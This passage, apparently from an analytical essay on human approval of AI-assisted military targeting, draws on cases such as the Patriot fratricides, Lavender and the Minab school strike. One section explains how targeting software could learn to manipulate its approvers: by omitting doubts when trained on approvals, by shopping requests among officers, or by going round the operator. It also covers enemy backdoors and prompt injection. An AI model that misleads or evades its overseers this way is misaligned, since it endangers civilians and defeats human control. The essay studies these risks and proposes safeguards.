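The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was labelled as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when it was labelled as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if such labels were reliable, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

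The cadets had no experience as officers and were not under fire. Studies in other fields suggest that experts do better at their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their real work, the studies found much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for experienced targeting officers, if they have enough time and information to use their expertise.

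### Two friendly jets

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's operators believed they were under attack. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the operators had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery also lacked a proper link to its headquarters, where someone might have recognised the jet.

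Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's performance and pointed out that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which was not the situation in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier produces a worrying number of false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles, it would raise about 4 false alarms and 9 true ones, so friendly aircraft would cause almost a third of the alarms. Crews trained mainly to recognise missiles had little preparation for that.

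### Twenty seconds a name

The best-known allegation of careless review concerns Israel's Lavender system. In an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. By their account, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90 percent of the identifications correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

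The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call reports that reviews lasted only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. A low standard of confidence could still lead to many wrong attacks, but the commanders who set it would then bear more of the blame than the officers who reviewed the names.

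If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking that a target was male would catch a case in which Lavender had linked a militant's phone to his wife. But even an attentive reviewer would have missed most of the errors the officers described, such as marking a male rescue worker or a man with the same name as a militant, because the check did not test whether the man was a militant.

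The 10 percent error rate is uncertain. It comes from anonymous sources, and the staff who checked the sample presumably used the army's own intelligence, which could have been wrong about the same people. The rate also depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

### A thousand nominations

How many mistakes a human reviewer catches can depend heavily on the evidence they see. In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with independent evidence, such as a new drone image, catches 80 of the wrong targets. A reviewer who sees only the original image and the confidence score the software produced from it catches 20 and lets the other 80 through, although this system also has a human in the loop.

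Reviewers also reject valid targets. Suppose the one with independent evidence wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 900 valid targets, and the one who sees only the machine's evidence rejects 2 percent:

| | No review | Machine's evidence only | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Valid targets rejected | 0 | 18 | 90 |
| Valid targets approved | 900 | 882 | 810 |
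| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 8.3% | 2.4% |

The reviewer with independent evidence prevents 60 more wrong attacks than the other reviewer but loses 72 more valid targets. That is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than 1.2 times as bad as a lost target (72 ÷ 60). A wrong attack is almost certainly that much worse in a planned strike, since the staff can look at a rejected target again the next day but cannot undo an attack on a family. On a ship under missile attack, wrongly rejecting one target could get the whole crew killed, so this more cautious reviewer might be the worse choice.

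Independent evidence also takes time to gather and study. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours of work at ten minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. A commander who wants them all reviewed by the next morning needs far fewer reviewers at the faster pace.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If each reviewer catches 20 percent of the wrong targets and their mistakes are unrelated, 64 out of every 100 wrong targets get through, compared with 80 with one reviewer. But two people looking at the same outdated image tend to miss the same things, so the number could stay close to 80.

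### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own website.

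Several outlets, citing officials, report that US forces used outdated intelligence that listed the site as military. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its investigation since then.

US forces used AI in the Iran campaign. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications, and helps staff choose targets and weapons. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, publicly described its use in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. An officer who relies on such a draft judges whether the strike is lawful less independently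 than one who starts from the evidence.

Nobody has established that AI proposed the school as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, declined in March to comment on AI's role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources blamed people, and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

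The more serious allegation is that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation made this allegation to Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If it is true, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. The company has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

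CNN's sources described nearly the opposite failure, in which people overrode correct warnings from the software. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

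Both accounts could be true, since senior commanders might have bypassed warnings in one system while more junior staff waited for Maven to flag the problem. The Pentagon's report could show who saw what, but so far the public has only the accounts of anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their agencies. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that people briefed on the inquiry still did not know who had failed to verify the data.

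There was evidence that could have saved the school. Satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Centcom had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team checked the site before the strike, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* from the Ukrainian outlet Focus.ua. Even a careful reviewer who saw only the main database would have had little reason to object.

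AI may have contributed by making the pace possible. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams worked in parallel and had prepared some targets beforehand. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets reached 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

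In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission said the attackers had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the account of an old base left on a target list, although planners could have had both kinds of information. On either account, the people who approved the strike needed to check whether the building was still military.

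### "The approval button"

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said that in many situations the person who formally decides lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

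An army could meet one of these conditions without the others. An officer with ten minutes but no second source has nothing to check the recommendation against, and one with a live drone feed but only five seconds has too little time to use it. Even an officer with both time and a second source may let recommendations through unchallenged if every refusal must be explained to an impatient general.

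In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect the problem to grow as systems improve. They argue that AI increasingly filters and ranks the options before a person sees them, so the person becomes a supervisor who questions less and accepts more. They call these effects measurable but give no measurements. Their prediction fits the laboratory findings about reliable aids, though an army could slow the effect by regularly testing its reviewers with known errors.

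Witnesses and researchers mostly discuss systems that make mistakes without misleading their reviewers. A system that was designed to mislead its reviewer, or had learned to, would be harder to check.

### The officer who distrusted the alarm

Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system signalled the launch of a US nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm to his superiors. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

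Petrov later said he had not been certain, but he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the warning system was new and flawed, and ground-based radars did not confirm the launches. In the invented example's terms, he was a reviewer with independent evidence. He also had some minutes to think, and his job was to report on the warning, not to decide whether to launch missiles in return.

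Petrov's situation also differed from that of most targeting officers. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any alarm is likely to be false, which makes disbelief a sensible starting point. A targeting officer who has approved 50 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Petrov's example supports keeping a person between a warning and a nuclear response, but it is weaker evidence about whether a tired officer will find the one wrong target in a list of several hundred.

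The Petrov incident is a single case that happened to end well. Another officer seeing the same screen might have reported the warning as genuine, and an officer as sceptical as Petrov might one day dismiss a warning of a real attack.

### When the people are wrong

People also make disastrous mistakes when the machine's information is correct. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

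Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment. The US Navy's inquiry suggests a less clear-cut story. Aegis had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but some crew members reported that it was descending. The large displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was going up or down, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings. The inquiry blamed stress and an expectation of attack for much of the misreading. Some of the crew may therefore have missed the correct information rather than rejected it.

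A well-designed automatic rule, such as one against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, could have saved the airliner, but a rule that treated any unidentified aircraft from an airfield used by fighters as hostile could still have destroyed it. The case is strong evidence that frightened people misread data, but it does not show how an automatic system with real firing rules would have performed.

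Human correction sometimes makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the angle needed to leave the deck safely, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that having a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. However, catapult launches suit automation unusually well because engineers know the deck, the aircraft and the desired result in advance. A targeting system has to deal with buildings whose use changes and enemies who try to deceive it.

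Published comparisons of people and targeting software are scarce and quickly become outdated. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Newer models may do much better. But even current figures of this kind would not measure how accurate a person is when working with the software, which is how armies use it.

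A fair comparison would give the same cases to people alone, to the software alone, and to people with the software, under the same time limit. The cases would need to include smoke, decoys and out-of-date maps in realistic proportions, and the testers would need to know the right answers from a source that none of the three had used. They would count wrong attacks and rejected valid targets separately, because a single accuracy score hides the difference. If the software alone made fewer errors of both kinds than people using it, the argument for human review as a way to prevent mistakes on those targets would be weak.

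The total number of attacks matters too. Suppose a staff working without AI attacks 100 targets in a week and 10 percent are wrong. With AI, it attacks 1,000 and 5 percent are wrong. Each attack is half as likely to be a mistake, but wrong attacks rise from 10 to 50. The extra attacks might shorten the war and save lives, or they might add little, as Steven Feldstein, a former US official, suspects happened in Iran. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

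## Could the AI manipulate the people whose approval it needs?

If a weapon can fire only after a person approves, software that has learned to get targets destroyed needs that approval. It can get approval by finding better targets, or by changing what the person sees or believes so that they approve bad targets too.

Manipulation means changing someone's decision by misleading them, showing them information selectively or pressuring them, instead of giving sound reasons. Every briefing leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't prove manipulation. A better test is whether the officer would have made the same decision after seeing all the relevant information the software had. Officers who trust a machine too much also accept its accidental errors, but those go in both directions, such as mistaking a bus for a launcher or a launcher for a bus. Manipulation would push toward one decision,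 for example by making a bus look like a launcher when a careful officer was about to refuse.

Omission is the most plausible form of manipulation because it requires neither a clever argument nor intent to deceive. The evidence for all forms is indirect and comes from non-military experiments.

### The hospital outside the blast radius

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how staff might use military software that recommends targets. The software ranks targets using intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and an analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a new plan that uses only the forces already nearby. The software shows that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the legal officer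 can then weigh that harm against the risk that the target will escape.

Suppose the target is a truck loaded with ammunition, parked 250 metres from a hospital, and the hospital's power line runs past the truck. A full account of the new plan would state that the bomb will probably kill one civilian and cut the power line, that 12 patients are on ventilators, and that nobody knows whether the hospital's generator works. A shorter account might state only that the blast is expected to kill one civilian, that the hospital is outside the blast radius, and that the truck will leave in six minutes.

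Everything in the shorter account is true, but a commander who reads only that account will probably approve the strike. After reading the full account, the commander will probably ask for a smaller weapon or wait until the truck has passed the power line.

Software could have much the same effect without leaving anything out. It could mention the power line on page four, list the strike between two much worse options so that it looks moderate, or display a countdown that discourages questions. The commander still chooses, but from options and facts the software has arranged. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

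The commander could ask whether the strike would harm the hospital indirectly, and the software might answer truthfully, but nothing in the short account gives the commander a reason to ask. Rereading all the sources isn't practical either. ARI lists AI's ability to process information at a scale and speed no human team can match as a military advantage, but this also means that no human team can fully check the AI's summaries in time.

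### Training on approval

Software could learn to leave out the power line without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains it on records of past decisions and rewards each report that an officer approved. For targets with some doubt about them, a full account wins approval 60 percent of the time, and an account that omits the doubts wins it 90 percent of the time. If the software omits the doubts with probability *p*, its average reward is

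0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*

The reward keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, so under this training the best policy is to omit the doubts every time.

The change can start by accident, even if nobody tells the software to hide anything and it doesn't understand what a hospital is. Suppose 5 percent of the early reports happen to leave out the doubts, and each round of training teaches the software to imitate the reports that officers approved. Each round then multiplies the odds of an omission by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). The share of reports without the doubts rises to 7 percent after one round, 57 percent after eight and 96 percent after fifteen.

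An army could avoid this by rewarding correct targets instead of approvals, but only if it finds out which targets were wrong. Suppose officers consider 100 doubtful targets. If the AI reports its doubts, they approve 60, of which 3 are wrong. If it omits them, they approve 90, of which 15 are wrong. The developer gives the AI one point for each approval and deducts *k* points for each wrong attack. Reporting doubts scores higher only if 60 − 3*k* is more than 90 − 15*k*, so *k* has to be more than 2.5. If the army discovers only one wrong attack in five, the penalty for each one it discovers has to be more than 12.5 points. Video of a collapsed building often doesn't show who was inside, so many wrong attacks could be recorded as successes in the training data.

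Armed forces have published little about how they train this software, so it is unclear whether any of them reward approvals in this way. But AI companies commonly train general-purpose language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model may therefore have learned to please its users before an army buys it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a system might play down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An officer who already wants to strike would then have less reason to hesitate.

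Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe a less obvious failure, in which training accidentally rewards software for proposing unimportant targets that are easy to confirm. Officers would approve more of its proposals and might conclude that it was improving. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, researchers have observed the failures they list in experiments with advanced models, and these failures could plausibly affect military systems. In other experiments that tested whether models would find ways past human oversight, some did.

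### A docile tool or a conscience

People were discussing AI advisers for soldiers long before language models could fill the role. In March 2001, a member of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, imagined a machine gun that would time its shots to hit enemies and miss friends. Rogers (2001), in *Re: Military applications of SI*, called this impractical, partly because people often can't tell friend from enemy even at arm's length. An enemy in civilian clothes could also hide a weapon before the gun's sensors detected it. Rogers predicted that "Humans will still pull the trigger," while machines evaluate sensor data, handle fire control and give advice.

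That describes many current systems well. Rogers did not consider whether the machine's advice might mislead the person deciding whether to fire.

In June 2002 the list returned to military AI. Stephen Reed worked at Cycorp, a Texas company that was building Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, partly for projects of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Introducing the company's work to the list in May, Reed (2002) named reinforcement learning, goal-directed behaviour and self-initiated tasks among the features Cyc did not yet have. Without these three, all of which today's AI agents have, Cyc could not have learned from experience that one-sided reports win more approvals.

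The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a benevolent AI that would develop its own moral judgment. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) agreed with Reed that such an AI could advise a battlefield commander, or even control a weapon, without moral damage, as long as its developers believed what they told it about the war. He would have liked to conclude instead that it should stay out of combat.

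Yudkowsky thought the main danger was that commanders "might want a docile tool" and would therefore cripple the AI's moral development. If his own institute sold an AI for placing advertisements and it refused to promote cigarettes, he would refund the customer and celebrate. He suspected that if a military project's AI refused to fight a particular war, the project would overrule it, probably with rationalisations, and might alter it if it still refused. His message doesn't discuss whether a person should approve each shot.

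Both the docile tool and the AI with a conscience could mislead an officer. The docile tool would have no objection to leaving out the power line if its training rewarded the omission. The AI with a conscience might disagree with the officer about what is right. If it simply refuses to help, the weapon doesn't fire and the officer knows why. But if it concludes that destroying the ammunition will save a town, it might also conclude that hiding the danger to the patients is justified.

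The same AI could also exaggerate the danger to the hospital to prevent a lawful strike. The Pentagon expressed a related fear when it argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into Claude. Yudkowsky's condition does not address either case, because it only requires the developers to be honest with the AI. An officer who relies on the AI's advice also needs the AI to be honest.

### Two hours at the keyboard

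Around the time of that exchange, Yudkowsky was testing whether an AI could talk people into something they were determined not to do. In a game called the AI-box experiment, he played an AI locked inside a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could let it out. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused to let the AI out, Yudkowsky had to pay $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July.

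Yudkowsky won both games. When a member of the list was surprised that anyone could change a committed person's mind in two hours, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the second game had taken about four. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

Nobody outside the games can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A person played the AI, so the games also don't measure how well a real AI can argue. Other players had mixed results. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

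The rules Yudkowsky published after the second game made the gatekeeper's job harder in some ways than an officer's. The gatekeeper had to keep talking and could not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asked for a test of something the AI had offered, such as a cure for cancer, the person playing the AI decided how the test turned out. One reader of the losing player's account said they would tell a real AI they needed to sleep on it and ask other smart people. An officer can do that when planning tomorrow's strikes, but not with only 90 seconds to decide.

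In another way, the officer is easier to persuade than the gatekeeper, who starts out determined to refuse. An officer is supposed to approve good targets and may already have approved forty that day, so the AI only has to make its case for the forty-first sound like the earlier ones.

### Going round the officer

Software that cannot persuade one officer to approve an attack might still bring about the attack by influencing someone else. Yudkowsky's rules excluded this, though he noted that if security were lax, a real AI could escape by "persuading a night janitor with a cellphone". He also proposed variants of the game. In one, the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but has no right to. In another, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a gift with a hidden trap.

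Both variants have military equivalents. A technician who is able but not authorised to switch a weapon to automatic mode might do so in response to a message that appears to come from headquarters. A strike plan can hide in its appendix an authorisation to attack every vehicle that leaves the site. An officer who reads only the first page would think the approval covered a single truck.

Software that distributes requests among officers can affect the outcome without persuading anyone. Suppose five officers are on duty, and each would approve a doubtful target 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of approval is 30 percent if the software asks only one officer, but rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, if it can send the request to the next officer after each refusal, even though every officer is just as careful as before. A rule that seems harmless, such as sending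 urgent requests to whoever answers fastest, could also favour the officers who read the least.

In a widely repeated story from 2023, a drone overcame its operator's refusals much more crudely, by attacking the operator. At a London conference that May, Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. Willison (2023) quotes the conference organiser's summary, in which a human gave the final "go/no go" but the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites. It attacked the operator because the refusals were interfering with its mission. In the version in Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, the drone also cut the communications system.

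None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton soon explained that it was a thought experiment, and the organiser corrected its summary. According to Undark, he still called the killing of the operator a "plausible outcome". The story is useful for thinking about what training might reward.

Whether attacking the operator would help the drone depends on what its software does when no answer arrives. If the drone may attack unless a person objects, a dead operator or a broken link prevents any objection. If the drone must receive a yes before it attacks, killing the operator ends its attacks, at least until someone else takes over. Requiring human approval therefore removes the reward for silencing the operator but leaves a reward for influencing the operator's answer. A weapon that a person only supervises could get the same result as the attack in the story, less conspicuously, by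 displaying its warning a second too late for the person to object.

Even badly chosen rewards wouldn't necessarily lead a drone to manipulate the people who approve its strikes. A drone that learns by trial and error would have to stumble on the tactic during training or be able to plan it. A simple drone that can only steer towards vehicles could do neither.

### Software that cannot argue

Sceptics can point out that much targeting software is equally limited. A vision model draws a box around a truck and adds a label and a confidence score. It cannot argue with an officer or send a message to a technician, and it contains no information about what would persuade either. Officers' training may also help them resist bad advice. In the aircraft identification test, West Point cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer less than half as often as comparable civilians.

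Past failures also support the sceptics. Public accounts of the Patriot shootdowns, the Lavender system and the strike on the school in Minab describe loose criteria, bad data and rushed decisions. They contain no evidence that software misled people to get an attack approved. An army with a limited budget could reasonably fix its outdated databases before working on safeguards against manipulation.

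But even a vision model can mislead officers through its confidence score. Suppose engineers retrain the model by treating every target that officers approved as a correct identification. A score of 0.9 gradually comes to mean that an officer would probably approve the target, but officers still read it as a 90 percent chance that a truck is a launcher. If tired officers approve too many blurry trucks at dusk, the scores for such trucks rise, which leads officers to approve even more of them.

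Armies are also adding language models to the software that commanders use, reportedly including Claude in the US system Maven. Even with no connection to a weapon, a program that summarises intelligence, answers an officer's questions and sends messages to other staff could choose which facts to present, make arguments and involve other people.

An officer's training is most useful against advice that looks wrong, and the short account of the ammunition truck looks fine. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT technologist who studies AI companions, says the most dangerous AI is one that "appears friendly but subtly manipulates our behaviour", not the "Terminator-type" whose bad intentions are obvious. MIT Media Lab's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* quotes this warning and applies it to weapons. The comparison with companion apps is loose, since an officer is not looking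 for friendship. But after months of good advice from a program, an officer will have some trust in it and will probably check its next report less carefully for omissions.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it seems, because a report that omits a fact, such as the presence of a power line, looks like any other short report. Investigators would have to compare the information the software had with what it displayed over many attacks, since a single omission could easily be chance. Suppose they found 20 important omissions, 16 of which made the attack look better. If the software were equally likely to omit facts for or against attacking, 16 or more of the 20 omissions would favour the attack only about 0.6 percent of the time. Nobody outside the armed forces has the records to make this comparison.

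### When the enemy writes the briefing

An enemy can also deceive the officer through an AI that is not itself deceptive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways. The enemy could corrupt the data used to train a model so that it learns subtle errors, or feed it false sensor readings during a battle. Someone with access to the model could also tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but recommends attacks on allied forces when a particular signal appears. Research suggests such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which experts try to provoke failures.

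An enemy might want to trick an army into wasting its missiles, or into bombing a hospital and losing the support of its allies. Suppose the enemy parks military trucks outside a working hospital, broadcasts fake radio orders from the building, and posts messages online saying that the patients left yesterday. The army's software finds all three and reports that the building is now a headquarters, confirmed by three sources.

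How convincing this should be depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose the officer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the building is a headquarters, which is odds of 1 to 4. If each source is four times as likely to appear when the building is a headquarters as when it isn't, three independent sources multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 percent. But if the enemy staged all three and would have done so whether or not the building was a headquarters, they are not evidence either way, and the probability is still 20 percent. Software that counts sources without checking where they came from will present a single deception as strong confirmation.

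Language models also sometimes follow instructions contained in the text they are supposed to analyse, a weakness known as prompt injection. One of the online posts could include an instruction for any AI reading it to list the hospital as empty. A human analyst would find that line suspicious, but the officer might never see it, because the model's summary would include only the claim that the hospital is empty.

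Long before AI, armies sometimes fooled human analysts with dummy tanks and fake radio traffic. Software that compares more sources than a person can read may catch deceptions that people would miss. But a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the others, so an enemy who obtains the same model can test tricks on it thousands of times before the battle. In the case of the hospital, an officer who sees only that three sources agree has little reason to stop the attack, but could stop it if a live view showed ambulances still arriving.

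## What would make human approval a real safeguard?

Human approval protects people only if the approver can recognise a bad attack and stop it. To do that, the approver needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the software recommending the attack, an understanding of how that software fails, freedom to refuse, and a working way to stop the attack. An officer with 90 seconds to decide can't arrange these things, so the army has to arrange them beforehand.

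### What the approver needs

If software labels a truck as a rocket launcher, an officer without enough time to check may approve the strike after reading only the label and the confidence score. ARI describes a naval officer who has time to read that an AI is 94 percent confident about an approaching attack boat, but not to ask about the remaining six percent.

An officer who has time but no independent evidence can only look longer at the same image. A view from another drone might show that the supposed launch tubes are drainage pipes. The officer also needs to know when to ask for that view. If tests showed that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes at dusk, a trained officer can demand another view of every truck it finds at dusk, without having to read code. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares the operator to a mortar crew, who need training but don't need to know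 Newtonian physics, although the mortar's developers must understand how it works.

Even an officer who spots the pipes may be afraid to refuse. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that officers who wrongly override the AI are personally blamed, while those who approve a bad recommendation can blame the AI. They cite an Israeli source who said that targeting staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. An army that wants officers to feel free to refuse should stop measuring performance by approvals, and should not punish a reasonable refusal even if the truck turns out to be a launcher.

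The officer's condition matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists self-control and the motivation to do the job properly among the requirements for an effective overseer. An officer in the fourteenth hour of a shift may have good evidence and still miss the pipes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and calls for explicit tests of reviewing power.

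Experts disagree about whether someone must always be able to stop an attack, for example if a bus pulls up beside the target after approval. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four definitions of meaningful human control from 2014 to 2017, three of which require an ability to intervene. DiNapoli considers this requirement too strict, partly because states already use weapons that don't meet it. DiNapoli thinks people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and that less control in one role requires more in another. But testing cannot reveal that a bus has just arrived, so a weapon that nobody can stop should be used only where the surroundings are unlikely to change before it hits.

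### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a launcher but would hold fire if children were nearby. The system tracks the commander's reason for holding fire only if it would notice the children and hold fire. A successful strike with no children present doesn't show that the system would have held fire if children had been there.

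Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A launcher detector trained mostly on photographs taken in forests could learn to detect forest tracks and then mistake a timber lorry for a launcher. Testers would have to show it launchers in streets and lorries in forests to discover this flaw.

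Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for a strike that happens after the radio link fails.

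Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineers know their detector is unreliable at dusk but assume its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but believes the detector works at dusk. Nobody both knows about the flaw and feels responsible for preventing the mistake. The engineers could fix this by briefing the commander on known failures before the weapon is used.

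Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's software security, its legal limits and the staff's ability to switch it off, among other things. They also distinguish control from good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is both in control of the weapon and guilty.

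Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the theory has a gap because reasons don't always favour a single course of action. Two careful commanders could disagree about whether stopping a launcher justifies the risk to a nearby farmhouse. Testers then have no correct answer to mark the software against. If the software shows only one option, it also hides a choice the commander should make.

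### When software only recommends

Amoroso and colleagues want to extend meaningful human control to decision-support systems. Under their standard, people would have to be able to check whether the software has perceived the situation correctly, form a considered judgment of its advice, estimate the effects of acting on that advice, and filter what the software provides. In the case of the truck, the officer would have to confirm that it is a launcher, decide whether to attack it, and work out what an attack would do to the farm.

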